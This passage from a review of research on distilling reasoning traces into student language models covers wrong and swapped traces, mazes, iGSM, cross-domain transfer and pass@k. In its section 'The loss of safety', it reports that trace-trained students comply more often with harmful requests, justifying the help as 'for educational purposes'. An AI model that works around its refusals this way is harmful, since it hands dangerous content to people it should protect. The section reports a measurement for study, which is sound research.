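Another experiment fixed the teacher's total number of attempts at 64,000 and varied the number of problems, from 500 problems attempted 128 times each to 16,000 problems attempted 4 times each. The researchers kept only correct traces. Average scores were nearly the same across this range for all four students, which supports the OpenThoughts finding that repeated answers can substitute for more questions. But a random sample of 500 problems can cover most topics in school competitions, so this result is weak evidence about training on a narrow subject.

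The most direct test used only problems the student could already solve. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base attempt each problem eight times and kept the problems each model solved at least seven times, which left 444 for the 8B model and 643 for the 14B. They then drew enough traces for these problems to match the size of their main dataset. Both students improved about as much as they did after training on 3,000 random problems. The students can't have needed the answers, but they could still have learned a new technique from seeing a familiar problem solved differently.

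Their detailed scores also help show whether the student gains a new ability or makes better use of an old one. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19.1% of problems in a single attempt and 62.8% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces more than doubled the single-attempt score, to 42.8%, but raised the share solved within 16 attempts by only 7 points, to 69.6%. For the other three students, that share rose by 7 to 12 points.

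So most of the improvement is in reliability, as the hypothesis predicts. The rise at 16 attempts may partly reflect new ability, but with so few attempts, a student could also solve more problems just because each attempt is more likely to succeed.

Li and colleagues similarly found that, after training on 17,000 traces, their student did about as well in one attempt as the untrained model did when given 2 to 16 attempts and credited if any was correct. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10% of the olympiad problems even with eight attempts, and it improved only slightly after training. The traces seem to bring out abilities a model already has, so they help little if it rarely finds a solution by itself.

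### Which tokens carry the behaviour

Yu and colleagues also compared two losses, which gives a hint about where in a trace the useful behaviour lies. Where the standard loss adds up −log p over the tokens of a trace, p being the student's probability for each, the alternative adds up −p. Their gradients, which determine how training changes the student's parameters θ, are related as follows:

∇θ(−log p) = (1/p) × ∇θ(−p)

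For a token with probability 0.01, the standard loss therefore produces a gradient 100 times as large as the alternative does, while at probability 0.9 the two gradients are almost equal. As a result, the alternative mostly ignores tokens to which the student assigns low probability.

When trained on short solutions averaging 426 tokens, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 37.4% with the alternative loss and 22.8% with the standard one. When trained on long traces averaging 9,062 tokens, it scored higher with the standard loss, at 45.6% compared with 40.5% for the alternative. Yu and colleagues suggest that surprising tokens in a short solution are mostly noise, while many of those in a long trace mark a change of direction, such as abandoning an approach or deciding to stop.

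Response lengths partly support this. After training on long traces with the alternative loss, Qwen2.5-7B generated about 29,000 tokens per response, twice as many as with the standard loss, as if it hadn't learned to end its responses. But Qwen3-4B-Base generated half as many as it did with the standard loss, so its lower score needs a different explanation.

### How wrong a wrong trace is

Yu and colleagues show two traces for a long product of fractions in which each numerator cancels the next denominator. The correct trace ends with 502. The wrong one uses the same cancellation but starts one term too late and ends with 503/2. They acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are nearly correct and that their conclusion applies mainly to errors of this kind.

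Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested how much error a student model can tolerate. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT solve training problems many times and, where possible, took one trace with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer for each problem, so that the two sets would not differ in difficulty. In a small sample they read by hand, six of the ten wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of the ten correct-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. One of these four, in counting the ways to choose a set of school courses, split the cases wrongly and counted some choices twice but still got the correct total of 9. Sorting traces by their answers therefore separates good reasoning from bad only roughly.

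The researchers then asked the same teacher for completely flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct ones. Gemma-2-2B scored 23% on MATH500 after training on correct traces and 19% after training on ordinary wrong ones. It scored 18% when a quarter of the traces were completely flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were, which is below the 12% it scored before this training.

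This is the best evidence that content matters. The student's loss at the start of training was nearly the same on the correct traces (0.57) and the completely flawed ones (0.59), so both sets were about equally familiar to it. The two sets differed mainly in whether the mathematics was sound. Each score is the best that student reached at any point in training, which inflates all the scores but is unlikely to produce a 15-point gap.

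Correctness also mattered on Countdown, a puzzle in which the student must combine three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The three students scored between 34% and 38% after training on correct traces and between 16% and 21% after training on wrong ones, which followed the rules but missed the target. The models could solve almost no Countdown puzzles before training, so they had less skill to draw on than in ordinary mathematics.

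Chandra and colleagues put more emphasis on another finding, that wrong traces from a model often train a student better than correct solutions written by people. On MATH500, Gemma-2-2B scored only 17% after training on human solutions. But that comparison changes the style as well as the correctness, and the human solutions had a much higher starting loss of 0.86. When the larger Gemma model paraphrased them, the student's score rose to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter student's rose from 30% to 37%. The advantage of wrong traces over human solutions therefore comes mostly from how well the text fits the student, and doesn't show that the errors are harmless.

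### Mazes and borrowed traces

All of these student models were pretrained on a great deal of text, and most on a lot of mathematics, before they were trained on any traces. They might use that earlier training to fill in a missing step or disregard an error. Training a model from scratch removes that possibility. If the task is simple enough, a program can also check every step of the model's trace, which is rarely possible with traces in ordinary language.

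Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The model receives the walls, a start and a goal, and has to write a path from start to goal. The reasoning traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to the horizontal and vertical distance remaining, ignoring walls. It then explores the cell with the lowest total, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. Each entry in the trace records that A* has added a cell to its list or finished with one, along with the cell's step count and remaining distance. A checker can replay these entries and stop at the first illegal one.

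The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes. One model was trained on the correct trace and path for each maze, and another on the paths alone. For a third, they randomly swapped the traces between mazes but kept the correct paths, so each trace looked right but described a search through a different maze.

On new mazes of the same type, the model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, the model trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and the model trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%. When the researchers trained on more open, cave-like mazes, swapped traces did much better than correct ones (89.1% against 56.2%), and another run from a different random starting point gave a similar result. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Reinforcement learning then raised the first swapped-trace model to 99.5%, though it still wrote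 no valid traces.

A swapped trace has no information about the maze being solved, so its content can't explain why it helps. Writing the trace may let the model do more internal calculation before it commits to a path, or training on such traces may teach it something general about grids. Comparing swapped traces with meaningless filler of the same length could help distinguish these explanations.

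One possible reason swapped traces beat correct ones is that a model trained on correct traces learns to rely on them, so a mistake in the trace can make the path wrong. Training on swapped traces forces the model to find the path some other way, which leaves it free to write any plausible search. On the test mazes, 36% of traces from the model trained on correct traces had format errors so bad that the checker couldn't read them, compared with 10% from the model trained on swapped traces.

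A smaller experiment that mixed the two kinds of trace fits this account. Accuracy fell when some of the traces were swapped and recovered when nearly all of them were. With a mixture, the model can't rely on the trace, but it can't safely ignore it either. Valmeekam and colleagues similarly suggest that consistency matters more than correctness.

### Word problems with a checker

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for arithmetic. The experiments used iGSM, which generates artificial school word problems and records exactly which quantities each answer depends on. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut), the number of manatees in a salt marsh is 3 more than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find how many organs the marsh has. The problem also includes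 an irrelevant sentence about walruses.

The solver has to find that there are 21 manatees with 21 + 18 = 39 organs each, and then multiply. To keep the numbers small, iGSM uses only the remainder after division by 23, so 39 becomes 16 and the answer is 14. The checker tests whether the trace defines each quantity before using it, calculates correctly, uses the right inputs and ends with the quantity in the question.

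The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. The results for altered traces look quite unlike those for mazes. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on correct traces got 98.8% right, the one trained on answers alone got 24.7%, and the one trained on swapped traces got 19.9%. Across all problems within the training range, the swapped-trace model again did worse than the answer-only model (81.7% against 87.6%). It did solve nearly every problem with up to four operations, but a model evidently doesn't need a trace for those.

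Scrambling part of each trace was less harmful. Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace. When they shuffled the first 10% of sentences, which held about 21% of the tokens, the model was as accurate as one trained on intact traces, even on problems longer than any in training, although none of the traces it generated passed the checker. Accuracy on 15-operation problems fell to 74.9% with 30% of the sentences scrambled and to 42.9% with half scrambled.

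These scrambled traces are unreadable, but they still contain the names and values from the original sentences, so the model may be computing the early quantities and writing them in scrambled form. A swapped trace has none of that information. On this task, the useful part of a trace seems to be the problem's intermediate results, in any form the model can use.

The study's main result is that a model trained only on correct traces can still get the right answer after writing an invalid trace, and that this becomes more common as the problems go beyond its training. At 15 operations, 0.5% of the model's correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share was 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, or 750 of 2,376 correct answers.

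Some of these 750 cases are less striking than they seem. In 352 of them, the trace didn't follow the required format. Another 384 passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because they didn't match the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. But the checker rejects such a step even if the wrong quantity happens to have the right value. Some of the answers may also have been right by luck, since answering zero every time would be right about 15% of the time. At 23 operations, about 2,470 of the model's responses lacked a correct answer, a valid trace or both. Answering zero in all of them would get roughly 370 right, half of the 750.

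A model may have done useful reasoning even when its trace is invalid. Puduppully and colleagues note that they didn't measure whether a trace is faithful to the process that produced the answer.

One apparent sign of planning can come from the training data. Models trained on iGSM usually calculate only the quantities they need, and earlier researchers took this as evidence that the models plan ahead. But the training traces also leave out unnecessary calculations. When researchers instead trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its own traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

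### From small models to pretrained ones

Both studies found that a model can reach correct answers without writing valid traces. Their results differ on whether a trace from another problem helps, so neither gives a general rule even for small models. Each study also used only one rigid trace format and one kind of problem. Puduppully and colleagues say their results don't extrapolate directly to the most capable systems.

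Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their maze experiment with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, using A* traces written out in English. On mazes of the kind used in training, the model solved 1.3% before this training, 99.7% after training on paths alone, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped traces. On mazes with long corridors, which it hadn't trained on, it solved 78.2% after training on paths alone, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped traces.

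Valmeekam and colleagues describe this as largely consistent with their main results, because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the untrained model. But training on paths alone brought the same improvement, so the swapped traces added nothing, while correct traces added 21 points on the unfamiliar mazes. On cave-like mazes, paths alone did best, with 61.5%, and swapped traces did worst, with 38.1%. The researchers note that the model may already have seen maze problems in pretraining, which would explain why it needed so little help. They also cite a companion study of pretrained models, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which they say found similar results in question answering.

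For long mathematical traces, the closest equivalent to swapping is in the last row of Li and colleagues' table, where every step came from some other trace. Each step was individually sound, and the correct solution still appeared after the trace. The 32-billion-parameter student trained on this data ended up 10 points below where it started, whereas the small maze models gained more than 70 points from traces about the wrong problem.

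## Tests outside the subject of the training data

A student that has only copied the format of its training traces should do badly in subjects the traces didn't cover, while one that has learned when to check a result or drop a bad approach should do better, because those habits are as useful in coding or chemistry as in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning did poorly in the first well-known tests of this kind, but later experiments found that the results depend heavily on the data, the student and the length of training.

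### Changing the rules of a card game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, popularised the view that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorises its examples, while reinforcement learning (RL) teaches rules that carry over to new situations. They tested models on two tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the new rule. In a navigation task, the model had to follow written directions through city streets, using compass directions in training and relative directions such as "left" and "right" in the test.

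The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to follow the output format, then continued with either reinforcement learning or more fine-tuning, using equal computation. On the text version of the card game, success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with more fine-tuning. On the text version of navigation, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with more fine-tuning. This low score suggests that the fine-tuned model kept giving compass directions.

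But these fine-tuning examples had no long reasoning. For the card game, the target response listed the cards, their values and a formula that makes 24, but not the search for that formula. The result therefore applies to data that is close to answer-only. When Chu and colleagues added earlier mistakes and a checker's feedback to the prompts, the student still did worse under the new rule, but the responses it imitated were short in that test too.

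The two methods also differed in how much feedback the model got. During reinforcement learning, the model could revise a formula after a checker rejected it. Training improved success under the new rule by 0.5 points when the model had one attempt per problem and by 6 points when it had ten.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin et al., 2025) traces much of the failure to the prompts. If every training prompt states the same rule, the student can ignore the rule and still answer correctly. Varying the instructions during training removed this shortcut, and students then followed rules they hadn't seen. Adding written-out reasoning to the training data helped with harder versions of the tasks, such as using five cards instead of four, or larger grids in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

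### From mathematics to other subjects

A changed card rule is a small step compared with a change of subject. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks, and on tasks that need little reasoning. They summarised each model with a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

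A positive index means a model that improved at mathematics also improved elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning had consistently higher indices than fine-tuned ones, which often had negative indices on tasks that need little reasoning. These models differ in many other ways, though, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One learned to imitate correct traces from Qwen3-32B, and the other used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

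| Test | Before training | Teacher's traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The student trained on traces carried some of what it learned over to graduate-level science, where it gained 13 points, but it lost 8 points on code and 27 on following instructions.

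The index can mislead because it uses relative gains. A third student, which imitated the teacher's responses with thinking switched off, averaged 45.2 on the other reasoning tests, while the student trained on traces averaged 45.3. Yet the third student's index for those tests was 741.5 and the trace-trained student's was 68.6, mainly because the third student gained so little on mathematics. The rise on ACPBench also dominates the average. All three students rose from 10.7% to between 65% and 70% on that test, but the base model may have scored low simply because it failed to answer in the expected form.

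A formatting problem could also explain the drop to 2.3% on HaluEval, where the answer is yes or no. Guessing would score far higher, so the student was probably no longer giving answers the scoring program could read. That is a defect, but it isn't evidence that the student lost the underlying knowledge.

By contrast, *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) reports that, of the training strategies compared, only fine-tuning on long reasoning chains consistently improved other kinds of reasoning. Further pretraining on mathematics and distillation of short solutions helped little or not at all. The comparison didn't include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't contradict Huan and colleagues' ranking, but it suggests that training on long traces transfers better than other ways of teaching mathematics by imitation.

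### Training for eight passes instead of one

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that the earlier student models had been trained too briefly. They used the same base model and teacher as Huan and colleagues, and trained on 20,480 correct traces for questions from OpenR1-Math-220k. One pass over the data produced the familiar pattern, with AIME 2024 rising from 14.7% to 44.3%, LiveCodeBench rising by less than 5 points, and IFEval falling from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a learning rate (the size of each training update) one fifth as large, IFEval fell to 40.5%, close to what Huan and colleagues had found.

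They then trained for eight passes and tested the student along the way. These are averages over three runs with different random seeds:

| Passes over the data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Average tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| A quarter | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| One | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
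| Two | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| Four | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| Eight | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Scores outside mathematics first fall sharply, then recover and pass the starting level. The score on HaluEval, where Huan and colleagues' student model had collapsed, ended at 72.8%, up from 54.7%.

The token counts help explain the dip. After a quarter of a pass, the student writes very long responses, many of which must hit the 32,768-token limit before they reach an answer. It has learned to write traces as long as those in the training data, but not yet how to finish them. Ren and colleagues describe a geometry problem on which the student, halfway through the first pass, derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. After eight passes, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, got a different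 result by a second method, then found and corrected the faulty step.

This is good evidence that learning the format is separate from learning to use it, and happens first. Length alone can't explain the later gains, since the student scored lowest in science and code when its responses were longest. But after training, the student still writes about nine times as much as the base model on GPQA-Diamond, so part of its improvement probably comes from reasoning at greater length.

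Repetition mattered more than variety in one comparison. Training on 2,500 examples eight times gave 61.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while training on 20,000 examples once, with the same batch size and number of updates, gave 48.0% and 46.8%. Variety still helped, because training on 20,000 examples eight times, in larger batches, gave better results than either. Clear overfitting appeared only when the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes.

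Not every model's IFEval score recovered. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, rose from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench after training on mathematics traces, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3% and did not recover. InternLM2.5-20B also finished below its starting score on IFEval. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on code traces from OpenThoughts3 instead, its IFEval score rose to 73.7% and its AIME 2024 score rose to 60.3%, which was most of the gain that mathematics traces had produced.

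Ren and colleagues also compared imitation with reinforcement learning, using the same base model, questions and number of updates. Imitation scored 66.0% on AIME 2024, against 19.7% for the better of two reinforcement learning runs. But that run was probably weak, since Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with reinforcement learning from the same base model. Ren and colleagues don't claim that imitation has a general advantage, and they didn't match the total computation. Each team's preferred method may have won partly because the team used a weak version of the other method.

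### What has to be in the data

Ren and colleagues also varied the data. One version deleted the traces and kept the teacher's worked solutions, which makes it answer-only data. Another paired the same questions with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, which are short and often skip steps. A fourth dataset had nothing to do with competition mathematics. It contained 20,000 long traces from the arithmetic game Countdown. These are the scores for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes:

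| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
| Full traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| Answer-only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 | 2.11 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 | −0.45 |
| Countdown traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 1.36 |

(The starting score on GPQA-Diamond is 44.1% here and 41.8% in the paper's appendix.)

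Deleting the traces removed nearly all of the gain on AIME 2024. The answer-only student was still trained on a correct, step-by-step solution to every problem, so the benefit must come mostly from what the traces add, such as the search, the checks and the extra length. Training on full traces also gave better results on code and science, although for the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base the two versions were about equal on code, at 31.0% with traces and 31.8% without.

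Answer-only data did better on the two tests of ordinary assistant work, IFEval and AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval uses open-ended requests, and the responses here were scored by a reward model trained to predict which ones people prefer. Neither test needs much reasoning, and the direct, finished responses in answer-only data are closer to what scores well on them. This is the clearest case in these experiments where reasoning data and general instruction data have different effects on a student, even though every training question was about mathematics.

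Fine-tuning on the human-written solutions lowered scores on almost every test and cut the LiveCodeBench score nearly in half. Anyone who tested fine-tuning only with data like this would conclude that fine-tuning doesn't generalise. Ren and colleagues note that earlier studies of whether it generalises often used NuminaMath.

The most surprising result comes from Countdown, a game that requires only basic arithmetic. Training on it raised AIME 2024 scores by 27 points. Countdown traces consist almost entirely of trying a combination, seeing that it fails and going back. A student could have learned this procedure from them, but not number theory or geometry. This supports Yu and colleagues' view that students mainly learn behaviours that organise what they already know.

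The result doesn't rule out every version of the format account, because the Countdown student also learned to write at length. The earlier experiments with damaged traces suggest that length alone isn't enough, since students that wrote long but disconnected traces gained little or nothing. The student also needs relevant knowledge to organise. Countdown traces raised InternLM2.5-20B's score only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME 2024 and from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH500, while mathematics traces raised its scores to 16.7% and 80.3%.

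### Students that only grow wordy

The format account fits the smallest students much better. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same mathematics traces. The 4B and 8B models recovered from the dip but gained less than the 14B model. The 1.7B model's scores fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500, from 9.1% to 7.0% on LiveCodeBench and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Its average response grew from 1,700 tokens to 16,800 on MATH500 and from about 950 to 28,900 on LiveCodeBench. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

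Ren and colleagues describe this student's gains as marginal or negative on every test. The results they report are slightly better than that, since the student's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. But it clearly didn't learn to solve harder problems.

They also measured how well the trained students predicted the teacher's text in 11 long traces. The 14-billion-parameter student had its largest advantage over the smallest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The smallest student can write "wait" but seems not to have learned when the teacher would write it, as one would expect if it had picked up the format of the teacher's reasoning without the habit. However, 11 traces are a small sample, and a larger model should predict most kinds of text better anyway.

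### The loss of safety

The same training made students more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a set of 300 such requests, had GPT-4.1 score the responses from 1 to 5, and counted only a 5, full compliance, as a successful attack. The success rate for Qwen3-14B-Base was 20.0% before training, 23.3% after training on answer-only data and 53.7% after training on full traces. The two datasets had the same questions and solutions, and neither had anything to do with harm, so the traces themselves must account for most of the rise.

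The base model often refused in a sentence or two. After training on traces, the student would begin with a warning, justify the task as "for educational purposes", and then provide the harmful details with caveats. A program that searches for such phrases flagged 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after answer-only training and 67.3% after training on traces. The program flags any response with more than two matching phrases, so longer traces are more likely to be flagged, which probably exaggerates the difference.

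Ren and colleagues suggest that the loss of safety is also a form of generalisation. The traces teach the student to keep looking for ways around obstacles, a habit that helps with code and science but may also lead it to work around its own refusals. This explanation is plausible but untested. Alternatively, any training on thousands of long, compliant responses may weaken refusals, whatever reasoning the responses contain. Training on long traces with shuffled steps would help distinguish the two explanations.

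### Easier to imitate, worse to learn from

Models trained on correct traces for the same problems can differ in how well they solve new ones. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* compared two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated R1) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, on about 500,000 mathematics problems. All five tests were also in mathematics, so the paper tested generalisation to new problems but not to other subjects.

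Students fitted the R1 traces far more closely, with training loss settling at 0.2 to 0.3 per token, compared with about 0.6 for the gpt-oss traces. But students trained on the R1 traces averaged about 5 points lower for three Qwen models and 21 points lower for Llama-3.1-8B (29.5% against 50.5%). Neither more training steps nor a higher limit on response length closed the gap.

The loss on R1's traces was low largely because they contained more routine text. After training, the words that mark a turn in the reasoning had similar losses in both datasets, 1.5 for R1 and 1.8 for gpt-oss. For example, if routine tokens have a loss of 0.05, a dataset in which 10% of the tokens mark turns with a loss of 1.5 has an average loss of 0.20, while one in which 30% do, with a loss of 1.8, has an average of 0.58. The student seems to have learned the first dataset much better, although it is only slightly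 better at predicting the important tokens, those that mark turns.

The traces also differ in structure. A model labelled 33% of R1's steps as proposing a new idea and 62% as following one through, compared with 23% and 75% for gpt-oss. R1 often moved from one proposal to another without working out either. Students trained on R1's traces did the same, and some returned to ideas they had already abandoned. Deleting a random 10% of the steps before training did little harm to these students and sometimes helped them, but it clearly hurt students trained on gpt-oss traces, where more of the steps depend on each other.

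To test whether the branching was a cause, the researchers counted steps with words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" and dropped the traces with the highest share of such steps. Keeping the half with the lowest share raised Qwen3-8B's average from 57.4% to 59.6%. Keeping the other half lowered it to 56.2%. Dropping the longest fifth of the traces instead cut the average to 54.5%, so length doesn't explain the benefit.

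Filtering closed only about 2 points of the 5-point gap between the two teachers for this student, so branching is at best part of the explanation. The ranking of the teachers also varies between studies. R1 was the better teacher for Qwen2.5-7B in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but they trained on only 5,000 problems, a hundredth as many. Traces that are harder to fit may need more training before they help, much as Ren and colleagues' students needed several passes.

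### Whether a student can solve new problems at all

All of these scores measure how often a student succeeds, which leaves open whether it can now do something it previously couldn't. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this with pass@k at large k. To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n include at least one success:

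pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for code and problems with images.

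The curves can cross, as in this example. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. If training makes it solve six of them every time and the other four never, both figures become 60%. The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve fewer of the problems. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

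By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 student scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. They conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns from a teacher, while reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Their conclusion about distillation depends on a single student, however, which had trained on 800,000 examples. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025), a report on a small Microsoft model, also found that distillation raised pass@k substantially.

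*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) examines what the teacher contributes. The researchers distilled one student in a way meant to transfer the reasoning pattern but no knowledge the base model lacked. The student's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but it didn't solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts. DeepSeek's student improved on both measures. The researchers conclude that distillation widens that range only when it adds new knowledge. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' results, where most of the improvement was in reliability.

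Another reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), disputes the use of pass@k, because a model can reach a correct number through bad reasoning and gets more chances to do so as k grows. The paper therefore counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is correct and a judge model accepts the reasoning. By ordinary pass@k, base models caught up with the trained ones, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained models kept their advantage. A manual inspection found that the base models often reached right answers through flawed steps.

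Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the traces themselves. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound trace, as did 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. Their sample was small, but the judge in the other study was an 8-billion-parameter model, which can make mistakes. Lucky answers are also very unlikely to explain the results for code, where a program has to pass every test.

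Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can with a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems.

Pass@k can't show that a model is unable to solve a problem. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). A rise in pass@k at large k therefore means that some solutions went from very rare to less rare, and better habits could cause that without any new knowledge. For example, if a solution depends on 20 decisions, a student that makes each one correctly half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts and will almost certainly fail 256 times in a row. If training raises its accuracy on each decision to 90%, it succeeds 12%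 of the time.

So if training only helps a student model use its old abilities better, pass@k should barely change. That prediction holds for short problems but may fail for long ones. If the student can solve a wider range of problems after training, that is good evidence that training did more than make it reliable at what it could already do occasionally, but weak evidence about whether it gained facts, methods or steadier habits.

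### New and altered problems

Contests held after a base model's release help to separate transfer from recall. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, both school contests, took place after the Qwen2.5 base models were released. In the comparison of R1 and gpt-oss traces, the Qwen2.5-7B student scored 45% to 47% on AIME 2025 and 39% to 43% on HMMT 2025, depending on the teacher. Guha and colleagues had measured only 8% on AIME 2025 for the instruction-tuned model of the same size, and recall of published answers can't explain much of the difference.

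The choice of teacher mattered less on the newer AIME, though. Students trained on gpt-oss traces led by 12 points on AIME 2024 but by only 2 on AIME 2025. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the change may just reflect which problems came up, but it's still a reason not to compare datasets on AIME 2024 alone.

New contest problems still resemble old ones, so some researchers change the mathematics itself. *MatheMagic* (2025) uses counterfactual tasks, in which a transformation alters the normal rules and the model has to work out the change from examples. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on eight transformations and tested it on one they had left out. They also trained it on a single transformation and tested it on the others. Neither kind of training taught the model to work out rules in general, and the researchers conclude that it had memorised superficial patterns.

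*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where student models fine-tuned on step-by-step solutions do well on familiar kinds of problems but fail on unseen ones or on problems that combine several skills.

These failures are hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' Countdown result, in which practice at one narrow game helped with competition mathematics. The tasks may require different skills. Searching and checking are useful on almost any contest problem, and a capable base model already knows the mathematics involved. In a counterfactual task, some of that knowledge is wrong and the student has to set it aside, which it can't practice on traces that use ordinary mathematics.

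## Measurements inside the trained model

As the dispute over pass@k showed, benchmark scores can't settle whether a student has learned new methods or just uses old ones more reliably, so some researchers look inside the model. For every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers can record these activations, alter them while the model writes, or compare a student's parameters before and after training. If training on traces mostly switches on an ability the base model already had, other ways of switching it on should work too, and a small change to the parameters should be enough to do it.

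### Steering a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models reason without changing any parameters. They paired base models with reasoning models built on them. DeepSeek had distilled four of the reasoning models from R1, and the fifth was QwQ-32B, which they describe as trained with reinforcement learning.

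They first looked for recurring kinds of reasoning step. They collected 430,122 sentences from the reasoning models' traces and averaged the activations over each sentence. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each list of activations from a few entries in a dictionary of patterns. Such dictionaries usually have thousands of entries, but this one had between 5 and 50, which forced it to sort the sentences into broad groups. A language model read samples from each group and described what the sentences did. Between 10 and 20 groups captured the behaviours reasonably well.

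Next, they found a steering vector for each group. This is a fixed list of numbers, v, that they add to the base model's activations, h, with some strength c:

h′ = h + c × v

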